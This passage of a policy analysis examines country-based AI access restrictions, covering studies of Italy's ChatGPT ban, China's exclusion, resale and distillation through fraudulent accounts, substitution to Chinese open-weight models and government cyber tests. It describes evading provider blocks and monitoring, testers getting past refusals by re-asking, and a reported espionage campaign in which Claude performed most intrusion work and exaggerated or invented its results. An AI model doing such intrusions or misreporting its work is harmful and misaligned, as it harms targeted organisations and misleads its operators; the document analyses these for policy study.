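David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, published the first results within three weeks of the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered.

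The 50% figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to download. An average user in the sample had a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Even among those users, broader measures of output showed no statistically clear change.

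A year later, the economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant change in overall output, but Italians became less likely to close "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. On an average day 1.4% of users closed one, and the ban reduced this by almost half a percentage point.

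Surprisingly, for two business days, less experienced programmers, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky identified by the age of their accounts, were about 10% more likely than expected to produce something. Project owners also accepted more of these programmers' proposed changes. The economists suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. They cite an experiment in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. When they corrected for testing many outcomes at once, the rise in accepted changes held up well, but the rise in output became doubtful.

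A later study of the same ban, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It examined 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, including all four weeks of the ban. Italian users' output, measured by new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% while ChatGPT was unavailable. They also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although that result is statistically weak. Output returned to normal after OpenAI restored access.

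| Study | Users, all countries | Compared with | Part of the ban covered | Effect on Italian output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | over 8,000 | Austria, France | first five working days | Releases down about 50% for two days, among users with a listed organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | first four working days | No clear change overall; up about 10% for two days among the less experienced |
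| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | all four weeks | Down 6.4% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at too short a period. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues estimate a fall of 8.7% in the first week alone, roughly the same days for which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The two teams also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a programmer had done anything on a given day, so someone who wrote half as much code as usual still counted as active. But they got broadly similar results when they counted actions instead. The teams also disagree about beginners, who lost the most output according to Bonabi and colleagues.

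These studies suggest that losing ChatGPT in 2023 reduced Italian programmers' output on public projects by between zero and several per cent. Losing a model in 2026 would probably reduce output more, since programmers now hand whole tasks to models that make far fewer mistakes. None of the studies measured anything about safety.

### Getting around the Italian block

Many Italians looked for ways to keep using ChatGPT. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index. The increase averaged 21 points over the week but had mostly faded by the end. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated both figures by comparing Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. They think searches fell because people had found what they were looking for.

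Searches for VPNs don't show how many people used one, and the economists had no daily figures on VPN use. They did have figures for Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. Ordinary use of Tor hardly changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites and firewalls to recognise, was about 9% higher over the week. These figures cover everyone in Italy, most of whom were not programmers. They show that the ban led people to look for workarounds, but not what share of ChatGPT's Italian users found one.

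The Italian case provides even less evidence about substitution, the move to another model. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard reached the European Union only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, and their more specific dates are more convincing. The main alternative for programmers was GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code. To test whether people switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot supported with the rest. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They consider the two figures similar and conclude that few people switched. The gap is in the direction expected if some people switched, but it is too small, given the margins of error, to show whether they did.

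An Italian who lost ChatGPT in April 2023 had few options besides evading the block or doing without it. A user who loses a model in 2026 has several good alternatives, so the share who switch (s in the misuse test) is likely to be much higher than researchers could have observed in Italy.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic exclude China

In China, OpenAI itself blocked access to ChatGPT and has never lifted the block. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, new users needed an IP address and a phone number from a supported country, and OpenAI's list excluded China, Russia and Iran, among others. The Chinese government also wanted to keep ChatGPT out, for its own reasons, and told the country's large technology companies not to offer it.

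For a year and a half, Chinese developers could still build products on OpenAI's models with little trouble by sending their requests through another country. In June 2024, OpenAI warned them that it would begin blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) reports that OpenAI had kept detecting such traffic from China.

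Within days, the Chinese competitors Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and the start-up Zhipu AI offered OpenAI's customers in China free use of their models and help moving their software over. Microsoft, however, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, said that eligible customers in China could still use them on computers outside the country. Well-connected companies could therefore keep the same models under a different contract, while small developers had to switch to a Chinese model or find a way around the block.

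Anthropic had never supported China either, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported country, wherever the organisation operates. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help competitors through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

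Anthropic's rule restricts access by company ownership, so its effects differ from those of the Italian ban and the June 2026 US order. A Singaporean engineer at a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore lost access under Anthropic's rule, but a Chinese citizen at a German firm in Berlin did not. The US order would have barred both. Ownership is also easier for a provider to check than nationality, at least for companies that sign contracts in their own name. The rule does little to stop customers who hide their identity.

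### Scientists who used ChatGPT without permission

The best measurement of how well OpenAI's exclusion worked comes from scientific writing. Bao and colleagues reasoned that if the exclusion had been effective, papers from excluded countries should show almost no sign of ChatGPT. Scientists often post a preprint, an early version of a paper, before a journal accepts it, so changes in writing habits appear quickly in preprints.

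To detect the use of ChatGPT in abstracts, the researchers collected thousands written before it existed and had ChatGPT "polish" each one. They trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate" and underused others. The classifier combined four standard statistical methods and labelled an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The researchers tested it on abstracts left out of its training data and on 70 journal papers whose authors had declared that they used AI. It was more accurate than two popular commercial detectors.

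They applied the classifier to abstracts from three preprint archives covering fields from computer science and physics to medicine. By August 2023, it flagged about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries where ChatGPT was allowed. Over 80% of the preprints from excluded countries were Chinese, so the study provides much less evidence about Russia or Iran.

| Period and archive | Difference in ChatGPT use, excluded minus permitted countries |
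|---|---|
| November 2022 to early February 2023, biology and medicine | 0.0 percentage points |
| November 2022 to early February 2023, computing, physics and related fields | −2.1 points (not statistically significant) |
| November 2022 to March 2024, biology and medicine | +7.9 points |
| November 2022 to March 2024, computing, physics and related fields | +2.2 points |

These estimates account for differences between subjects and months. In the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only widely available chatbot of its kind, scientists in excluded countries used it about as much as those elsewhere, and the gap appeared later. Some of the later text may have come from other models, but the gap was visible before Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public in China at the end of August 2023.

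Scientists in China have more reason than most to want help with English, so they might have used ChatGPT even more without the block. To account for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. ChatGPT use was still 2.2 points higher where OpenAI did not allow it. This comparison is fairer, but it assumes that Chinese and South Korean scientists wanted ChatGPT equally, which nobody has shown.

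The method has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They never observed anyone using ChatGPT. They trained their classifier with prompts they wrote themselves, and scientists in different countries may use different ones. They applied it only to abstracts, so it would miss an American scientist who used ChatGPT to write code but not to polish English. It also could not identify who typed the prompt, since a Chinese scientist might have sent the draft to an editing service abroad.

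The classifier's error rate is too low to explain the result. It wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from the years before ChatGPT existed, with similar rates for both groups of countries. If OpenAI's block had worked, the Chinese figure should have stayed near that level, but it reached 22%. The study is therefore good evidence that the block failed to keep scientists out. Its title, which describes greater use of ChatGPT where it is prohibited, could be read to mean that prohibition increased demand, but the study is poor evidence for that. It was published in *Quantitative Science Studies* (Price, 2025, *Journal Article*).

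Polishing an abstract is also one of the easiest ways to use a model despite a block, because it takes one short session and the scientist loses little if the attempt fails. A Chinese hospital that wanted a model to monitor its network day and night would need an account that kept working.

### The market in resold access

An industry now sells excluded users access to American models. Some sellers offer ready-made accounts, while others pass customers' requests to the model through accounts they control, so that the provider sees a customer in a permitted country. Bao and colleagues describe such services appearing soon after ChatGPT's launch.

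By 2026 resellers were openly selling Claude in China, despite the block, for as little as a tenth of Anthropic's price, according to research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, summarised in TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. They can charge so little because they exploit free trial credits, split one subscription among dozens of people, or pay with stolen credit card details.

China's Ministry of State Security has warned that resellers may encrypt traffic poorly, keep customers' data, or secretly substitute a different model for the one advertised. The ministry has an interest in steering people towards Chinese models, but its warning is plausible because buyers have no contract with the American company and no way to complain to it.

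Resale also weakens safeguards without removing them. The model still refuses some requests, and the provider's filters still check each one. But when dozens of strangers share an account, the provider can no longer easily follow one person's behaviour over time. If it bans the account, the attacker and the dozens of programmers sharing it lose only a cheap subscription. In the terms of the misuse test, people who come back through a reseller face a lower B than they would as ordinary customers.

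### Distillation by Chinese laboratories

The most valuable customers of such services may be other AI developers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

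Anthropic said the laboratories had reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The resellers mixed the laboratories' requests with ordinary customers' traffic to make the requests harder to spot, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

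These are Anthropic's own counts, and they support its case for tighter export controls. Anthropic attributed the campaigns by matching network addresses, payment patterns and other technical traces that outsiders cannot check. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much the laboratories learned from them. DeepSeek's share looks small for training a large model, though answers aimed at a particular skill may improve a model much more than random ones.

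If the account is broadly right, the exclusion of China failed to stop some of the organisations it was most meant to stop. Supporters could answer that it still made distillation harder. Instead of paying for one large account, a laboratory had to use thousands of fake ones, which takes effort and leaves traces that investigators can connect. Without the exclusion, there might have been far more than 16 million exchanges.

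Anthropic's terms forbid customers anywhere from using its models to build competing ones, so it could have closed the accounts for distillation, whatever country they came from. The country rule also lets Anthropic refuse a customer before there is any evidence of distillation. This is useful against a known laboratory that applies in its own name, but if the laboratory hides behind a reseller, Anthropic still has to detect the distillation first.

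### The 2025 espionage campaign

Both sides of the argument over access restrictions can cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic already listed China as an unsupported country, so the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the campaign should not have had an account. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against technology, finance and chemical companies and government agencies.

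Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It explored networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, sorted the stolen data and wrote up its own progress. People stepped in at only a few points. The operators used mostly ordinary open-source tools, and the novelty was in how they organised the work and how much of it Claude could do at once. Claude tended to exaggerate its results and sometimes invented them, which hindered the operators because they had to check its claims by hand.

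This case strongly supports critics of country blocks. A state intelligence service can obtain foreign phone numbers, payment cards and front companies more easily than almost anyone else. If regional restrictions can't stop the group they target, the people they exclude are likely to be harmless.

However, once Anthropic noticed the campaign, it spent about ten days working out its extent. It banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the victims might still have noticed the intrusions, but no AI company could have connected the attacks or cut them off.

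This success came from the closed service and its monitoring, and the ban on China contributed little. Anthropic could have observed the group just as well if it had allowed Chinese users, and perhaps better, since the operators would have had less reason to hide their location. The monitoring also detected the campaign late, after a small number of intrusions had succeeded. The public knows only about campaigns that a provider caught and chose to disclose.

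The attackers chose an American model whose use Anthropic monitored, although capable Chinese open-weight models were available in 2025 and would have hidden the operation from Anthropic. Presumably the American model was enough better at the work to justify the risk. So c in the misuse test was probably well below 1 for this kind of attack at the time. As open-weight models improve, a similar group has less reason to accept monitoring. A tighter block would also push it toward open-weight models.

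### Who is stopped

Country blocks work best on organisations that have something to lose by breaking the rules. Many companies forbid staff to use VPNs or Tor on work computers, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so evasion in Italy probably happened mostly on private devices and at home. A bank or a hospital can't build a service on accounts that a provider may close at any moment, and its auditors will ask where the access came from. Anthropic expected to lose revenue from Chinese-owned companies, which suggests that many of them were ordinary paying customers who would leave when told to.

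Individuals with a modest need, such as a scientist with an abstract to polish, often get around a country block. So do laboratories and intelligence services, for whom the extra effort is small compared with what they gain. Whether people get through depends on how willing they are to break rules and how much they want the model, neither of which is a good guide to whether they are dangerous. Among people who do intend harm, those who get through are likely to be the most capable.

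Blocks may stop some casual offenders. Research on digital piracy, cited by Bao and colleagues, suggests that restrictions can discourage casual users even when they fail against professionals. A bored teenager or a petty fraudster might give up after one failed registration. No study has measured this effect for AI misuse, and it is less likely where cheap resold access is easy to find. Deterring casual offenders is still the most plausible way that excluding a whole country would reduce harm, but it depends on their not having easy access to another model.

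## Chinese open-weight models as substitutes: who uses them and how well they are safeguarded

By 2026 a user who lost access to an American model could easily switch to a Chinese one. Use of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai and other Chinese developers has grown very fast. Most of that growth came before the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Critics of the order cite the growth as evidence that American restrictions push people toward Chinese models, but it has a simpler explanation.

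### Usage on OpenRouter

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a company that lets developers use hundreds of models through a single API. It measures usage in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They suggest that American attempts to stay ahead by restricting access may have sped up this change.

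*Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported the 61% figure on 25 February, three and a half months before the June order. The figure therefore can't reflect that order, though it might reflect the chip controls that began in 2022, which Graylin and Rosenwasser also have in mind.

According to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025), Chinese open-weight models accounted for 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024, and Chinese models averaged 13% over 2025, with a peak of nearly 30%. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) calculates that the Chinese share among the nine largest vendors rose from 15% to 52% in the year to mid-April 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models led for the 30th week in a row in the week ending 22 November, so the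 current run began around the start of May.

These percentages are hard to compare because they cover different sets of models. In that November week, the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%. The other three, all American, processed 19 trillion, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). The Chinese share of the top nine's tokens was therefore 85%.

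### Whom OpenRouter represents

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and companies that want to switch between models easily, so they are more likely than most AI users to try a cheap new one. Its figures do not include, for example, a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the platform does not cover the whole market.

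Its token counts also give great weight to software agents, which sent 79% of the tokens by November. An agent rereads its instructions and files at every step, and in October the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a person's. Developers have good reason to give this repetitive work to the cheapest model that can do it. Free offers distort the counts further. The consultancy Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in one week's tokens to free access to one Chinese and one American model.

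Open-weight models, Chinese and otherwise, rose from 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, yet closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. The change looks even smaller outside OpenRouter. Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, found that in July 6.1% of its customers that buy AI paid for platforms that serve open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI continued to dominate.

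American companies account for a good deal of the growth. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports that Chinese models overtook American ones among US companies on OpenRouter in March and processed about 58% of those companies' tokens by July. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* gives a lower share, above 30% in every week since 8 February with a peak of 46%, up from an average of 11% the year before. The two sources presumably count differently, but both show the increase starting in the winter. US companies could use nearly every American model at the time, so country-based restrictions can't explain why they moved to Chinese ones.

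### Usage after 12 June

If the order had pushed many users toward Chinese models, the Chinese share should have risen noticeably after 12 June. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, argues that Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.2, took Anthropic's customers while Fable 5 was unavailable. It gives weekly shares for eight developers on OpenRouter, but adding these up by country gives a different result.

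| Week in June 2026 | Five Chinese developers | Three American developers | Anthropic alone | Z.ai alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 66.8% | 33.0% | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 (order on the 12th) | 67.6% | 32.3% | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 67.2% | 29.7% | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 65.8% | 29.4% | 17.6% | 6.7% |

Chinese developers' total share hardly changed. Z.ai gained, but DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent lost about as much, so GLM-5.2 seems to have competed mainly with other Chinese models. The three American developers lost about three points to developers outside the table. Anthropic's share peaked in the week it launched Fable 5, then fell by three points. But total traffic was growing, so Anthropic still processed more tokens at the end of June (5.6 trillion a week) than before the launch (about 4.6 trillion).

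The daily figures for Z.ai also fit poorly with a rush away from American models. Before the order, its older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, traffic that the weekly table appears to leave out. In the three days after the order, its traffic fell to between 36 and 50 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but traffic was also low on the Monday. It jumped to 231 billion only on 16 June, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, and within days most of that traffic had moved to the new model. Interest in a new model explains this timing better than the loss of Fable 5.

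This is a weak test of what a longer restriction would do. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies had built anything on it, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 remained available as a fallback. The order also cut off Americans, and the weekly shares do not separate American users from foreign ones. Nobody has published comparable figures for British hospitals or Indian banks, whose choices matter more to the argument. The June data do rule out a large and immediate move to Chinese models among OpenRouter's customers.

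### Price, control and the risk of losing access

Price is the best-documented reason for choosing Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90% less than the leading American ones. Digital Today links the gap in usage partly to American companies moving away from flat-rate subscriptions, which made heavy users pay for each token.

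Lindy, an American start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June, the same month as the order, but chief executive Flo Crivello talked about costs and expected to save millions of dollars. Lindy's bill for running models fell by 90%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, which also lists Airbnb and DoorDash as adopters of Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Alibaba's Qwen "very good" and "fast and cheap".

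Published per-token prices overstate the savings for some tasks because the cheaper model can use more tokens. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed 16,000. At a sixth of the price per token, that difference would reduce the saving from about 83% to about 56%.

Many companies also want control over the model. Yacine Jernite, who works on machine learning and society at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says companies are looking for cheaper systems that they can own and adapt, which at present often means Chinese models (许, *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*). Companies mostly need a model that is good enough for the job, so a better one has to justify its price. According to the same article, GLM-5.2 came within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 on one test of agents, at about a fifth of the cost.

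The risk of losing access influenced some users. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge* reports that Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, told AFP that losing Fable 5 was a powerful prompt to see open models as an alternative. It also reports that Oren Michels, chief executive of Barndoor AI, said a product is much less reliable if it needs one specific frontier model. Michels suggested buying from several suppliers, though these could all be American. Gordon reports that Japan also suggested it might turn to an American company, OpenAI, to strengthen its cyber defences.

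Governments and large institutions probably care more about access than start-ups do, because they plan further ahead and find it harder to change course. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin" after the order. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios it was too early to tell. Both men commented within weeks of the order, and a ministry's choice of which model to build on could take a year to appear in any data.

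So price seems to explain more of the measured shift than restriction does. This weakens the argument that restrictions push people to Chinese models, since many current users would have chosen those models anyway. But it strengthens the argument that users who lose access can easily switch, because a company that already sends its routine work to DeepSeek has the accounts, software and experience to send the rest there if it loses an American model. Cheap and familiar substitutes help criminals as much as companies, so in the misuse test they raise s, the share of attempts that move to another model after a restriction.

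### Three launches after the order

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that three launches in the days after the order were responses to it. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model a day after that, and the Japanese company Sakana released Fugu Ultra.

Z.ai could not have built GLM-5.2 in a day, because training and testing a model with 753 billion parameters takes far longer. Z.ai gave the model to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* notes that the company had released GLM-5.1 in the same two stages in March, which also suggests that Z.ai was following an existing plan.

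It may still have brought the date forward. i-SCOOP notes that Z.ai published no benchmark results at launch, which is unusual for such a large model and could be a sign of haste. The site also gives the launch time as 5:21 pm, the same time of day that Anthropic had received Lutnick's letter, which could be a deliberate joke or a coincidence.

Z.ai's marketing was plainly a response to access restrictions. The company wrote on social media that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" and mentioned models that can suddenly become unavailable. According to SemiAnalysis, it advertised GLM-5.2 as having "no regional limits". Its shares rose by more than 30% the following Monday, although investors were also reacting to a strong new model.

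There is less evidence about the other two. Rio's government built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, which is much quicker than training one from scratch, but a city administration is unlikely to have adapted, checked and published a model within two days of an unexpected order. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no evidence of when the work began. Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". However, *Quantitative Analysis* describes Fugu as a small model that coordinates other models. If those include closed American models, Sakana's claim is overstated, because export controls could still cut off access to them.

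The order therefore gave these developers a selling point for products they were almost certainly already making. It could still have helped them, since customers who hear that American access is unreliable may consider alternatives they would otherwise have ignored. 许 reports that GLM-5.2 had the fastest uptake that Vercel, a web application host, recorded in 2026, and that its number of customers there grew about 80-fold by the end of its first full week. Nobody can say how much of this growth came from the order and how much from a cheap, capable model with a good launch.

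### The British and American test of Kimi K3

The harm from substitution depends on what the substitute can do and how readily it helps attackers. The most useful public evidence is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two government institutes tested the model in July, before its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights.

For the first part, they used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In each task, the model is given a known flaw and must build a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches. An early stage is crashing the engine. Later ones are reading and writing the engine's memory at will and then controlling which instructions it runs. The last and most severe is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program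 on the target.

The second part was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
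| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | not given | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the 76% figure and GLM-5.2's zero. Kimi K3 was the better of the two Chinese models but performed well below the American ones. Even so, the institutes conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack.

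Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But the American models were tested with their system-level safeguards off, and a criminal with an ordinary account can't use the version that scored 76%. The test shows that the American models are more capable, but not that they would be more useful to that criminal.

The misuse test gives a rough idea of how these two facts balance. In the network attack, Kimi K3 succeeded about 15% as often as the two best American models, so c was about 0.15. If every attacker moved to Kimi K3 after a restriction (s = 1) and Kimi K3 blocked nothing (b = 0), the restriction would reduce successful attacks only if the American model's safeguards had been stopping less than about 85% of attempts. For arbitrary code execution in the browser engine, c was zero, so a restriction would help unless the safeguards already stopped every attempt.

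One success in ten attempts is very little data on which to base a policy. Two successes would have lowered the threshold from 85% to about 70%. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success, though on a real network the failures might alert the defenders.

UK AISI estimates that a full run on the simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the cheaper model can complete the hardest steps, and V4-Pro did worse on this network than Anthropic's older and smaller Sonnet 4.5.

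The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse on hacking than on general tests. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training it on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of that skill. If this is right, a closed model's safeguards also limit what models distilled from it can learn, whatever country they are built in. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking ability, and the test results fit both explanations.

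### Weak refusals and lost monitoring

Kimi K3 did not refuse to attack a network, which is a failure of refusal training. DeepSeek V4-Pro did slightly better in UK AISI's tests because it occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The testers got around these refusals by asking again a few times. They reported that safeguards hardly impeded them with any of the recent open-weight models they had tested.

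Chinese developers could train their models to refuse harmful requests more firmly. This would help most when people use the models through someone else's service, since anyone with the weights can undo the training.

Developers of open-weight models also can't monitor how people use downloaded copies, whatever the developer's nationality. Neither OpenAI nor Moonshot can see what people do with copies of their open-weight models, gpt-oss and Kimi. CAISI compared open-weight models, including several from DeepSeek, in late 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, gpt-oss solved 49.5%, compared with 40% for DeepSeek V3.1, 35.5% for the earlier R1-0528 and 16.7% for the original R1. Gpt-oss also beat all three DeepSeek models on CVE-Bench, a second cyber test. An attacker who wanted a capable, unmonitored model at that time did not need to choose a Chinese one.

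Gpt-oss was also far more popular than Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI called the most capable Chinese model at its release. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had fewer than 5% as many downloads from Hugging Face as gpt-oss had in its own first month. By June 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking was Chinese, but that was because Chinese developers were publishing the strongest open models. American models as capable as Fable 5 would create the same problem if their developers released the weights.

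CAISI also found a risk that does depend on where a model comes from. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. A ministry that uses the model to summarise news or advise citizens might care a great deal about this, but it matters much less to a hospital searching for software flaws.

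Switching to a Chinese model does not always remove all monitoring. Many American start-ups use Chinese models through hosting companies such as Featherless and OpenRouter, which keep the data in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Such hosts can monitor their customers, but someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to run the model privately or find a host that does not, so monitoring falls most among the users who most need it.

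### How long open models take to catch up

UK AISI estimates how far open models trail closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well and comparing release dates. It gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. The institute's range of four to seven months comes from these two results.

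The range is less precise than it looks. UK AISI used only a few simulated networks and treats that comparison as the weaker one. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The estimate also covers only closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. If open models followed those two with the same lag, they would have matched them between August and November. Kimi K3 did not complete a single browser exploit, which suggests that the hardest skills may take longer.

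Estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. DeepSeek said in the spring that it was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Gordon, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimated six to nine months for the best Chinese models. UK AISI's figure dates from July, and both Chinese and US developers have released newer models since. By November, OpenRouter's customers were using Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as well as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, according to 陈. The gap on cyber tasks could now be wider or narrower.

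The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a restriction can delay attackers. If a closed model with a dangerous new ability comes out in January and an open-weight model matches it in June, a government that cuts off foreign users in March can deny attackers that ability for three months at most. After that, they can download the open-weight model. Critics and Anthropic said that a Chinese model had already caught up on the flaw-finding technique at issue in the June order. If they were right, the order could not have delayed attackers' access to that technique.

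A restriction might also lengthen the lag by making distillation harder, or shorten it by sending customers and revenue to Chinese developers. The usage figures from June show little sign of the second effect, but 18 days was too short for either to appear.

Defenders get some of this time even without a country-based restriction, because attackers have to get past the developer's safeguards while only closed models have the new ability. Cutting off foreign users adds protection only against attackers who would have got past those safeguards, and foreign defenders lose access during the same months. In the example above, a British hospital that loses access in March gets an equally capable replacement in June, at the same time as the people who want to attack it.

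## Mythos and the defenders outside the United States

How much a British hospital loses in those months depends partly on who maintains its software. Windows, web browsers and much of its other software are used worldwide, so an American company with a powerful model can fix those programs for everyone. But the hospital's booking system and the links between its wards and laboratories are specific to it, and no American company is going to check them. Anthropic gave its Mythos models first to large American software makers and then to organisations abroad. That second stage had barely started when the June order cut foreigners off from the newest version.

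### How one model serves both sides

Programmers and attackers both have to find a software flaw before they can fix or use it. An attacker then needs an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to break into a system. Defenders write exploits too, because proving that a flaw can do damage helps them decide which of several hundred to fix first. A filter that checks only the request often can't distinguish defenders from attackers.

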